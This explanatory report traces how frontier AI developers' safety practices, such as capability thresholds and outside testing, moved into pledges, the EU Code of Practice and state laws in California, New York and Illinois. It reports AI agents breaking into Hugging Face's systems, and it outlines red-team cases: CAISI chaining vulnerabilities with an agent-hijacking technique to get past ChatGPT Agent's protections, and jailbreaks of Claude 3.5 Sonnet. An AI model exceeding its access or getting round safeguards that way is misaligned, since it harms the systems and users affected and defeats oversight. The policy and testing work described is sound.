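# Which informal AI developer safety norms become codified, and which remain unwritten

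## Unwritten norms and the stages of writing them down

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. They adopted several safety practices without being legally required to. They test new models for dangerous abilities before release, publish reports on the results, widen access in stages and warn one another about new kinds of attack. Companies and governments have since written some of these practices into company policies, joint pledges, codes and statutes. Others remain unwritten expectations among people in the field.

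Other organisations also shape these expectations. Independent evaluators test models and criticise weak testing by others. A prominent example is METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own. Several governments have set up institutes for the same purpose, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The largest developers exchange information on severe risks and work out common practice through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association.

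### What makes a practice a norm

A norm and a habit can look the same from outside, but a norm depends on other people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011, revised 2023) gives brushing one's teeth in the morning as an example of a habit, because nearly everyone does it but nobody does it because others do. The entry also sets out the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account of norms, in which people prefer to conform if others follow the practice and think people ought to follow it. They conform because they believe both conditions hold. The first belief is called an empirical expectation and the second a normative expectation.

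In a second account in the same entry, Geoffrey Brennan and three co-authors distinguish norms from mere practices by accountability, since norms give people grounds to praise and blame one another. *The Problem with Hart's Habits*, an essay on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, makes much the same distinction between behaviour that is merely shared and behaviour that has become a standard for criticism.

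An unwritten norm is a practice that developers expect of one another, and criticise each other for breaching, but that no standing document requires. A developer would be called irresponsible for releasing its most capable model without any safety testing, but not for writing its training code in an obscure programming language. A company can describe a practice in a blog post without promising to repeat it, so such a post is not a standing document.

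### How an outsider can know

People outside the companies cannot observe expectations directly and have to infer them. Regular behaviour is the easiest evidence to collect, but also the weakest. If every developer publishes test results, they may be following a norm, customers may have asked for the results, or each company may have found publishing them useful for its own reasons.

An observer can also make the opposite mistake and miss a norm because people avoid the situations where it applies. The Stanford entry describes an anthropologist's study of the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who hunted alone so that nobody could expect them to share their catch. An observer who counted shared meals would have found no norm of sharing, although that norm explains why they hunted alone. Similarly, a developer whose peers expect a safety report with every new model might call its next release a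 minor update to avoid publishing one.

Staff accounts are more direct evidence of the expectations themselves, but people often misjudge what others think. In one survey cited by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, every landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, yet they guessed that only half of other landlords would be. An engineer who reports that "everyone in the field does this" is similarly guessing about rival firms. Staff who speak for their employer also have a reason to make it look careful.

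Leaked documents avoid that last problem because they were not written for the public. But a leaked memo shows only one company at one moment, the person who leaked it chose it over others, and a draft rule may never have become practice.

The best evidence of an unwritten norm is how people react when it is breached, because blame distinguishes a norm from a habit. *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, Wildeford's essay from the Paris AI Action Summit of February 2025, describes how Google employees protested in 2018 against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google then announced that it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance. The protest is good evidence that many of its staff already expected this, but no evidence that other developers did. Google's own commitment to the rule proved weak. It later dismissed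 employees who protested against Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract with Israel, and it withdrew the pledge in 2025.

Reactions are also limited as evidence because they occur only when a developer breaches a norm and somebody notices. Silence may mean that every developer complies, that nobody outside can check, or that nobody minds. A claim about an unwritten norm is better supported when several companies follow the practice and their peers object when one of them stops.

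### The stages between habit and statute

Wildeford describes a typical route from practice to law. Individual companies adopt internal policies, then make pledges together with governments, and the practices that prove workable become industry best practice. If too few companies follow it, or it proves insufficient, legislators can make it binding. His model is aviation, where airlines adopted technical standards through their trade associations and regulators later built on them. The route can be divided more finely into six stages.

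| Stage | Who writes the text | Example | How a developer can get out of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwritten practice | Nobody | The expectation among Google staff before the 2018 pledge | It stops the practice |
| One-off statement | One developer, for one occasion | A blog post, or a system card (the report published with a model) | It leaves the statement out next time |
| Standing company policy | One developer | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | It edits or deletes the policy |
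| Joint pledge | Several developers, often with a government | The White House commitments of July 2023 | It withdraws and takes the criticism |
| Standard or code | A standards body, or a regulator with outside experts | The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI | It declines to sign or to claim conformity |
| Statute | A legislature | The EU AI Act | It persuades legislators to amend the law, or leaves the market |

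Norms do not always pass through these stages in order. Sometimes companies make a joint promise first and fill in the details with their own policies later. Leading developers made joint commitments at the White House in July 2023, and the UK government then asked companies to publish their individual safety policies before its summit that November. Wildeford's examples also partly contradict his sequence. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and the Emirati company G42 published safety frameworks (standing policies on severe risks) around the Paris summit, after governments had already gathered joint pledges in Washington and Seoul. Wildeford also doubts that AI norms will have decades to develop, as aviation's did.

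### Written, precise and enforceable

The table might suggest that a norm simply gets stronger from one row to the next. Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, give reason to be careful. They were writing about treaties, and they divided the legal character of a rule into three properties:

- Obligation: the rule legally binds those it addresses, so that others can judge their conduct under the general rules and procedures of law.
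- Precision: the rule defines without ambiguity what it requires, permits or forbids.
- Delegation: the parties have given a third party, such as a court or an agency, authority to interpret and apply the rule, to settle disputes and possibly to make further rules.

Each property is a matter of degree and can vary independently of the others. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere is binding and quite precise but delegates almost no authority. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a Cold War agreement on security and cooperation in Europe, is moderately precise and expressly not binding. These properties are also separate from how strict a rule is and whether anyone obeys it. Abbott and colleagues point out that a non-binding declaration can have the same content as a treaty.

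AI safety has a close counterpart to the Helsinki agreement. The UK government's *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (October 2023) sets out, over some forty pages, what a good safety policy might contain. Much of it is specific, such as the recommendation that outside evaluators be able to fine-tune a model (train it further on chosen examples) and test versions without safety mitigations. Other parts are vaguer. Evaluators should have "sufficient time", for example, but the document doesn't specify a number of days. The government wrote that it was not "suggesting or mandating any particular combination of policies", and it appointed nobody to check compliance. The document is therefore fairly precise, but it involves no obligation or delegation.

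The reverse combination is a law that orders developers to make their systems "safe and secure" without saying how. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) uses that phrase as an example of a high-level principle, in contrast to a specific rule that prescribes a particular test protocol. Such a principle can bind every developer and still leave them unsure what to do.

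How much a norm's vagueness matters depends largely on delegation, meaning whether another body has the authority to interpret the norm. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids "conspiracies in restraint of trade" in very general words, but American courts have had the authority to turn those words into detailed law. Abbott and colleagues observe that where no such body exists, the actors a norm is meant to govern usually interpret it themselves. Likewise, a developer that has made a loosely worded pledge decides for itself whether it has kept it.

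Precision also does not make a rule demanding. Abbott and colleagues give the example of drivers who normally travel at 50 miles per hour. A limit of 55 would not slow them, but an instruction to "drive slowly" may bring them down to 40. Exact wording can also define exceptions and loopholes.

A norm may have legal force before anyone writes it down as a duty. Wildeford notes that courts often look at what similar companies do when deciding whether a company was negligent. A precaution that is common in the industry, though not universal, can become part of the measure of reasonable care. A developer that skipped it could then owe damages, even if no statute mentions the practice. Wildeford presents this as a possibility under existing liability law and cites no ruling against an AI developer.

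Because the three properties are separate, lawmakers can add them in different orders. The international rules on the ozone layer began in 1985 with a binding convention in general language. The Montreal Protocol added precise duties two years later, and a procedure for dealing with non-compliance followed. Schuett and colleagues recommend a similar order for frontier AI, starting with a legal duty to follow high-level principles, under close oversight by regulators and third parties, and adding more specific rules over time. They argue that detailed rules introduced early could quickly go out of date and encourage box-ticking, because the risks are poorly understood and many safety practices are immature.

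Wildeford's route starts with specific practices, which companies try out voluntarily and legislators make obligatory once they have evidence that the practices work. Both proposals leave developers to work out much of the detail in the early years, but they differ on who oversees developers during that time. Schuett and colleagues assume that developers' incentives do not match the public interest, so they want regulators involved from the start. Wildeford concedes that voluntary pledges depend on governments and the public paying attention. Starting with principles also has a weakness, because it requires regulators who can judge whether a company's practice is adequate, and Schuett and colleagues assume that regulators have limited expertise and access to information. They accept that a reader who disputes their assumptions might prefer more rules from the outset.

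### Model evaluation in 2023 and now

The UK list of 2023 makes it possible to follow a single practice through the stages. It has nine headings:

1. responsible capability scaling, which ties stronger safeguards to stated levels of risk
2. model evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attacks on a model to find its weaknesses)
3. model reporting and information sharing
4. security controls, including protection of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model
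5. a reporting structure for vulnerabilities
6. identifiers of AI-generated material
7. research on the risks of AI
8. prevention and monitoring of misuse
9. controls and audits of training data

Many leading companies had already committed to the second through seventh practices in July 2023. A practice's place on the list does not prove that it was already a norm, because the UK government said that some developers already used some of the practices, while academics and civil society groups were still considering others. It also said that developers were already using model cards, an early form of the system card.

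Model evaluation was at the joint-pledge stage in October 2023. The government recommended that developers test for dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and for behaviour that neither users nor developers want. It proposed testing before, during and after training and again after release, and involving independent evaluators, especially before release. There was little basis for a binding standard, because many properties of a model had no accepted test and the government described the market for third-party audits as "nascent".

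The practice has since reached the last stage in the EU. The AI Act, passed in May 2024, requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the EU's category for the most capable models, to perform model evaluations. It also makes the European Commission responsible for supervising these providers through its AI Office. The Act thus raised both obligation and delegation from almost nothing.

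These norms have become more binding, but not more precise to the same extent. As Schuett and colleagues summarise it, the EU AI Act imposes only a general duty to evaluate models. The UK government's list was much more detailed about outside evaluators. It said they should have access to models without safeguards, to internal metrics and, where possible, to all the components of a deployed system, and should be free to discuss their results within limits. The government drew this advice from the ideas of companies, researchers and civil society groups, but published it in a non-binding paper.

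## How capability thresholds became a legal duty

Responsible capability scaling, the first heading on the UK government's 2023 list, is based on capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. Anthropic had published the first company policy based on such thresholds only a few weeks before the list appeared. By July 2026, three American states had passed laws requiring the largest developers to publish how they set their thresholds, and the EU had a code of practice with a similar requirement, though the norm lost some of its content in the process.

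### If-then commitments

The original idea was a conditional promise. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer whose author helped develop the idea in 2023, gives the general form: if a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place, and will delay release or further development if it needs more time to build them.

In the primer's worked example, the trigger, or "tripwire", is a model's ability to coach a malicious person through making and releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon, with a substantial chance of success. The developer may then offer the model only in ways that reliably prevent a determined user from getting such advice. It must also store the model's weights where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot do both should neither release nor keep the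 model.

Such a promise appealed partly because people could agree on it while disagreeing about the danger. Those who expect dangerous models soon can expect safeguards soon, while those who expect them much later, or never, can assume the promise will require little beyond some testing. The primer also presents voluntary adoption as a trial run, in which companies would find out what works before regulators made anything compulsory.

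It is hard to tell when a model has reached a capability threshold. The decisive experiment would give novices a model and a laboratory and see whether they produce a weapon, but nobody can run it. Most tests use easier tasks instead, such as answering questions about biology. A model that does badly on them is unlikely to replace an expert adviser, but a good score is much weaker evidence that it could. Developers can allow for this by strengthening safeguards when tests suggest that the threshold is near. Even so, a threshold clause leaves a great deal to the judgement of whoever chooses and runs the tests, usually the developer.

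ARC Evals, the evaluation group that later became METR, made the proposal under the name "responsible scaling policies". METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), which explained the idea publicly, is dated 26 September 2023, a week after Anthropic's policy took effect. Anthropic had already worked with ARC Evals and credited it with originating the approach. ARC Evals wanted outsiders to be able to check whether a company kept its commitments. It also wanted companies not to change their policies in "a rushed or opaque way", a concern that became more important once the policies had legal force.

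### From one company to twenty

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 19 September 2023. It covered only catastrophic risks, which Anthropic (2023) defined as harm directly caused by a model on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Its AI safety levels, loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials, set stricter security and release rules at each higher level. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, calls the promise to pause perhaps the most notable part.

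OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with their own policies, which the Carnegie Endowment primer compares. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework graded models from "low" to "critical" in four categories of risk. OpenAI could release a model only if it scored "medium" or lower after safeguards, and could develop it further only if it scored "high" or lower. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defined "critical capability levels" but did not specify safeguards for each level, so the company would choose them case by case. If safeguards were not ready in time, Google DeepMind could put the model on hold or "implement additional protocols".

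The norm became a joint pledge in May 2024, when sixteen companies at the AI Seoul Summit agreed to publish policies of this kind by the next summit, in France in early 2025. Four more companies joined later. The pledge added a deadline and brought in many companies that had not published such a policy before. Each company then wrote its own policy, so the pledge did not produce a common text.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published policies by December 2025, so at least eight of the twenty companies had not published the policies they promised. The twelve came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Most cover the risk of AI helping with biological weapons and with cyberattacks, and half cover the automation of AI research. METR found capability thresholds, the core of the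 original idea, in only nine of the policies. Those of Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA had none. Cohere's policy deals largely with other harms, such as malware, child sexual exploitation and illegal discrimination. A company could therefore appear to have adopted the norm by publishing a safety framework that made no if-then commitment.

### The EU Code of Practice

The EU responded to this variety by prescribing more of the content. Independent experts wrote its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, in a process run by the European Commission's AI Office. The Code explains how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act, and its safety and security chapter covers the duties for the most capable models. Those duties generally apply to a company that uses more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train a model for the EU market, according to a comparison of European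 and American rules that METR updated in July 2026. The AI Office can exempt a model above that threshold or include one below it.

A company that signs the Code must write and follow a safety and security framework. The framework has to cover four risks: CBRN weapons, loss of control over a model, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It must explain how the company assesses and reduces these risks, how it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and who inside the company is responsible.

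The Code also regulates the thresholds, which it calls "systemic risk tiers". A provision that METR reproduces requires signatories to define the tiers by model capabilities and make them measurable. At least one tier must be a level that the model has not yet reached, so a developer whose models have passed every threshold in its policy must add a new threshold. The Seoul pledge's results give no reason to think that every company would have done this unprompted, since three of the twelve policies had no thresholds.

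The Code requires less public disclosure than the companies had already accepted. Signatories give the framework to the AI Office but must publish a summary only if and insofar as it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk.

The AI Act's duties bind companies whether or not they sign the voluntary Code. Signatories, which include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, can show compliance by following the Code. A company that declines to sign, as Meta did, must make its own case to the Commission that it complies by "alternative adequate means". The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Article 101 of the Act allows fines of up to 3 per cent of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

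### California's SB 53

California instead made each company's own safety framework enforceable. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It followed SB 1047, a stricter bill that Newsom had vetoed in 2024, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) recounts. The new law took key elements from a state expert group's report, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

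Senator Scott Wiener authored the bill, and an analysis by the California Legislature (2025) lists three advocacy groups as the bill's source: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. The statute's stated justification is based partly on the developers' practice, though they did not write the statute. The full text, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), includes a finding that the major developers had already made safety frameworks "an industry best practice". The legislature added that not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently, and that reporting therefore had to be mandatory.

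SB 53 defines a "frontier developer" as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the usual EU threshold. The framework duty applies only to "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. The law's definition of catastrophic risk is much wider than Anthropic's was in 2023. It covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping human control.

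A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes how it approaches ten topics. The topics overlap heavily with the nine common elements METR identified in company policies, but the law leaves out some of those elements.

| Element of company policies | Policies that have it (of 12) | What SB 53 requires of the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | To describe how it defines and assesses them |
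| Security of model weights | 11 | To describe its cybersecurity practices |
| Safeguards on release | 12 | To describe how it applies safeguards in light of its assessments |
| Conditions for halting release | 9 | Only to describe how it reviews risks and safeguards when deciding on release |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Nothing |
| Testing that brings out a model's full abilities | 7 | Nothing |
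| Set times for testing | 9 | No timetable, but a summary of risk assessments with each new model |
| Accountability | 12 | To describe its internal governance and its use of third parties |
| Updating the policy | 12 | To review it yearly and publish material changes with reasons |

The statute requires developers to write about both the "if" and the "then" of the original proposal, but it does not require them to make the proposal's promise to wait until safeguards are ready. A developer that includes this promise in its framework has to keep it.

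Only the state's Attorney General can sue, for up to $1 million per violation depending on severity. Violations include failing to publish a required document, making a materially misleading statement about compliance, and failing to follow one's own framework, which made company policy a source of legal duty. The maximum penalty for a single violation is small, at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company in scope, although a series of violations could cost more. By comparison, the EU maximum for a company with $20 billion in revenue would be $600 million.

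Abbott and colleagues describe legal rules in terms of obligation, precision and delegation. SB 53 sharply increased obligation, but it left most of the precision to the companies and delegated little authority. California's Office of Emergency Services receives reports but has no power to approve a framework or order a developer to improve it.

### New York and Illinois

In his signing statement, Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. By then, New York's legislature had developed a tougher bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it. She objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements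 for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026.

The amendments replaced much of New York's text with California's, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026) describes. New York copied almost word for word the finding that frameworks were already an industry best practice. It also adopted California's revenue test for large developers and dropped an earlier requirement for outside audits. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a first violation now carries a fine of at most $1 million, where the original bill allowed $10 million, and each later one at most $3 million instead of $30 million.

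New York kept some features of its own. Its amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles the ten topics. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement identifying the company and its main owners, and pay a share of the cost of administering the law. An office in the state's Department of Financial Services will run the system and have the power to make rules. It could, for example, require companies to send it their frameworks. New York thus delegated more authority than California did, and the office could make the duties more precise without a new statute.

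Illinois followed with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the act as modelled in significant part on the California and New York laws. Its main addition is a yearly independent audit of whether the developer has complied with the framework and reporting duties. The framework duty in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is worded much like California's and omits the phrase "in detail", which appears in New York's.

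| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty begins | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Who must have a framework | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Same | Same |
| What it must contain | How the developer "approaches" ten topics | "In detail", how it "handles" the same topics | How it "approaches" the same topics |
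| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Who can seek that fine | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |
| Filing with the state | No registration | Disclosure statement, renewed every two years | Disclosure statement, renewed every year |

Registration in Illinois starts on 1 January 2027, a year before the framework and audit duties. In both New York and Illinois, a large developer that operates without a current disclosure statement risks a further penalty of $1,000 a day.

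### Rewriting a promise

A weakness of enforcing a company's own safety framework is that the company can change it. Suppose a developer has promised strong safeguards for any model above a certain threshold, and its next model is about to cross it. The developer could publish a new framework with a higher threshold or weaker safeguards, then release the model in full compliance. No California agency has to approve the new version, and SB 53 sets no minimum level of protection. The fines may even discourage ambitious promises, since a company that promises less has fewer commitments it can be fined for breaking.

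SB 53 makes such a retreat harder than it was under a purely voluntary policy. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, and failing to do so is a separate violation. The justification is subject to the ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith. The new framework must still explain how the developer defines thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, as the statute defines that risk. On a natural reading, a new version would not excuse a breach that occurred while the old one was in force.

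These rules make changes less opaque but do little to prevent rushed ones, so they address only half of what ARC Evals asked for in 2023. The 30-day period starts when the change is made, so a developer need not give advance notice, and the public may learn of a weaker safeguard after the model is already on sale. The statute also sets no standard for a good justification, so it might be enough for a developer to say, truthfully, that its competitors release models without the safeguard.

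The objection is therefore right that a developer can still lower its level of protection, though the reply is right that it must now explain why. How much the explanation hurts the developer will depend on customers, staff, journalists and rival companies, whose criticism also sustained the norm before there was a law.

Developers have less freedom to rewrite their thresholds under the EU's rules. A signatory that raises its thresholds must still have measurable tiers, and before it puts a model on the market, it must justify to the AI Office its judgment that the risks are acceptable. The AI Office can then question the substance of the new version as well as its publication.

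### One clause, from policy to law

Anthropic's 2023 policy covered help with CBRN weapons under its third safety level, which applied to models that would "substantially increase the risk of deliberately-caused catastrophic harm". Biological weapons were the first area for testing. The Carnegie Endowment primer found this threshold less specific than its own tripwire.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) took effect on 14 May 2025 with a narrower clause called CBRN-3. A model reaches this threshold if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and deploy them. The policy's example of a basic background is an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. A model that reaches the threshold needs a specified set of stronger safeguards. Because the policy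 was voluntary, Anthropic decided whether a model had reached the threshold, and outsiders who disagreed could only criticise.

Under the EU Code, which Anthropic has signed, the "significantly help" clause has to work as a risk tier. Tiers must describe a capability, which the clause does. They must also be "measurable", and because "significantly help" has no number attached, whether the clause qualifies depends on the tests behind it. Once a model reaches CBRN-3, Anthropic also needs a further tier that the model has not reached. Version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy included a possible one, CBRN-4, which covers substantial help to the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states.

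In California, the clause's effect depends on which document contains it. SB 53 penalises breaches of a developer's "frontier AI framework", which it defines as documented protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks. A developer could publish one document to satisfy the statute and keep a separate, stricter voluntary policy. It would then argue that only the first was binding, while the Attorney General could reply that the definition covers both.

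Suppose a developer's framework includes CBRN-3. The developer's tests show that a new model significantly helps biology graduates with the steps of making a weapon, and the company releases it without the promised safeguards. The Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million for breach of the framework. A public claim by the company that it followed the framework could be a second violation. The case would be much harder if weak tests had found no significant help. The Attorney General would then have to show that the company had failed to assess the model as its framework required, or that the model had crossed the threshold despite the test results. In either case, the penalty section of SB 53 provides for a fine but not for an order to withdraw the model.

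In New York from 2027, the same clause would carry a higher maximum fine for repeat violations. In Illinois from 2028, an auditor would also check whether the company had followed it.

A developer could also remove the clause before any of that happened. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, took effect on 24 February 2026, less than eight weeks after SB 53 did. It centres on recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap and risk reports, and it moves its notes on the AI safety levels to an appendix. If version 2.2 had been Anthropic's framework under SB 53, the company would have had until 26 March to publish the new text and a justification. For models released after the change, the Attorney General would have had to rely on the promises in version 3.0.

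## Red-teaming and testing by outsiders

Developers usually run the tests that determine whether a model has reached a capability threshold, and outsiders can check the results only if the developer gives them access. By November 2026, many laws, pledges and company policies called for some form of outside testing, but testers and companies still negotiated most of the terms.

### From invited experts to written duties

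OpenAI has used outside red-teamers since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022, according to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025). Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, it invited specialists to attack the model. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) thanks 41 of them by name and adds that taking part was not an endorsement of OpenAI's release plans.

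ARC Evals, later METR, also tested GPT-4 before its release. According to a passage reproduced in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, ARC still needed to test the final version and fine-tune the model to reliably judge its riskier abilities. METR described its early work with OpenAI and Anthropic as a pilot of "informal" procedures and wanted formal arrangements with commitments on access.

The practice became a joint pledge in July 2023, when Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments to the US government, as ANSI's *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust* (2023) records. The text, published as the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), has eight headings:

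1. internal and external red-teaming
2. sharing information about risks with other companies and governments
3. protecting unreleased model weights
4. rewarding outsiders who report vulnerabilities
5. marking AI-generated audio and images
6. publishing reports on models' abilities and limits
7. research on risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy
8. building AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer

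The red-teaming commitment covered every major public release of a new model within its scope. Companies had to draw on "independent domain experts" and pay significant attention to weapons, cyberattacks, tool use, self-replication and harms to society. They also promised to publish their procedures and the results of adversarial tests. But the text doesn't specify how long outsiders have for testing, which version they test or what access they get, and it doesn't require a company to delay a launch after a bad result.

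The commitments were also narrow in scope. They applied only to models more powerful overall than any the industry had already released, so they did not cover a new rival that only matched GPT-4. That September, a second group of companies signed a revised text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023). It compared each new model with the same company's best existing one, so it also covered companies behind the frontier. It added that red-teaming had to be consistent with privacy law and contractual obligations.

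President Biden's executive order of October 2023 then defined AI red-teaming and told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, to write guidelines for it. OpenAI's paper on external red-teaming says the guidelines drew partly on methods that companies like OpenAI had developed. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

AI companies wrote outside review into their safety frameworks. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, for example, committed the company to asking outside experts for feedback on its assessments of capabilities and safeguards. The EU AI Act goes further by requiring providers of the most capable models to conduct and document adversarial testing. Under the EU Code of Practice, signatories must also use qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find a suitable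 evaluator. The Code requires that evaluators have adequate access and resources, but a developer and the AI Office could disagree about what is adequate. California's SB 53 requires less. A large developer must describe its use of third parties in its framework and report how far they were involved with each new model, but it can comply by reporting little or no involvement.

### One exercise from start to finish

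In July 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) worked with OpenAI to test ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates websites and software for a user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) covers most of the steps in a red-teaming exercise.

**Recruitment.** OpenAI already had a voluntary agreement with CAISI, which had been evaluating its models for more than a year. CAISI supplied a team with expertise in cybersecurity and AI agent security. Other exercises recruit from the public. For a safeguard test described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic invited 405 people, mostly through an announcement on its website. Applicants described their experience of jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safeguards). The AI model Claude 3 Opus graded their answers for effort, skill and ethics, and Anthropic admitted the highest scorers.

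CAISI used early access to ChatGPT Agent to learn how the system was built, but red-teamed it only after its public release. OpenAI dates the collaboration to July and describes the testing as "ongoing", which suggests there was no fixed end date.

**Findings.** The team found two previously unknown vulnerabilities. It first thought OpenAI's other protections made them useless to an attacker, but then found that combining them with a technique for hijacking AI agents got past those protections about half the time. A sophisticated attacker could, in some circumstances, have taken control of the agent's session and impersonated the user on other websites. A team with less time, or with expertise in only one of the two fields, might have stopped at its first conclusion.

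OpenAI credits rapid exchanges with its government partners for resolving such vulnerabilities. In a post on its website on 12 September 2025, it presented the exercise as an example of how voluntary collaboration improves security. The company being tested therefore decided how to present the results to the public, as it had with GPT-4.

### Time and the version tested

No general rule sets how long outsiders have to test a model, and the time can shrink when companies compete. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside testers just days for evaluations that used to take months. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI responded that it had made its tests more efficient, partly through automation, and that it balanced speed and thoroughness well.

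Automation can shorten tests that use a fixed set of questions. It helps less with open-ended work, where testers need time to follow up an odd result, as CAISI's team did. Although the newspaper relied on unnamed sources, its report is good evidence of an unwritten norm, because people who had done the testing criticised OpenAI for a change that broke no written rule.

In the same report, former OpenAI staff said the company often tested checkpoints, copies of a model saved during development, and then released a later version. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were basically identical to what it released. If so, testing the earlier version made little difference, but outsiders could not confirm this without testing both. Two years earlier, ARC had listed a test of the final version of GPT-4 among its unfinished work.

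Outside investigators sometimes learn how much time they need only after they start work. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, then investigated at OpenAI's offices. They had planned to spend two days there, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, but needed six days over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data.

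### Testing by governments

At the end of the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, the British government announced that leading developers had agreed to work with governments on testing new models before and after release. It recorded the agreement in a chair's statement, which the companies did not sign. In April 2024 Politico reported that most of the leading companies had still not given the UK's AI Safety Institute access to models before release. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that such testing was a nice idea but very difficult to carry out.

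Whether the companies broke a promise depends on what they had agreed to. The government publicly described a plan for testing before release, and the companies did not publicly reject that description at the time. But the plan had no deadline and did not specify which models governments would test or what access they would have, so a company could say it supported government testing and was still working out how to do it.

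The US institute that later became CAISI then signed more definite, though voluntary, agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to test models before and after release. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* reported in November 2024 that the institute's first joint evaluation with its UK counterpart covered an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The institutes compared the model with three others on biology, cyberattacks and software development. It completed 90 per cent of the non-expert cyber tasks and 36 per cent of those at apprentice level. The testers also used jailbreaks to get answers that its safeguards should have blocked. Anthropic released the model before the institutes published their results. The jailbreak finding was not a clear reason to delay the release, since other AI systems had similar weaknesses, but the agreements did not specify what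 result would justify a delay.

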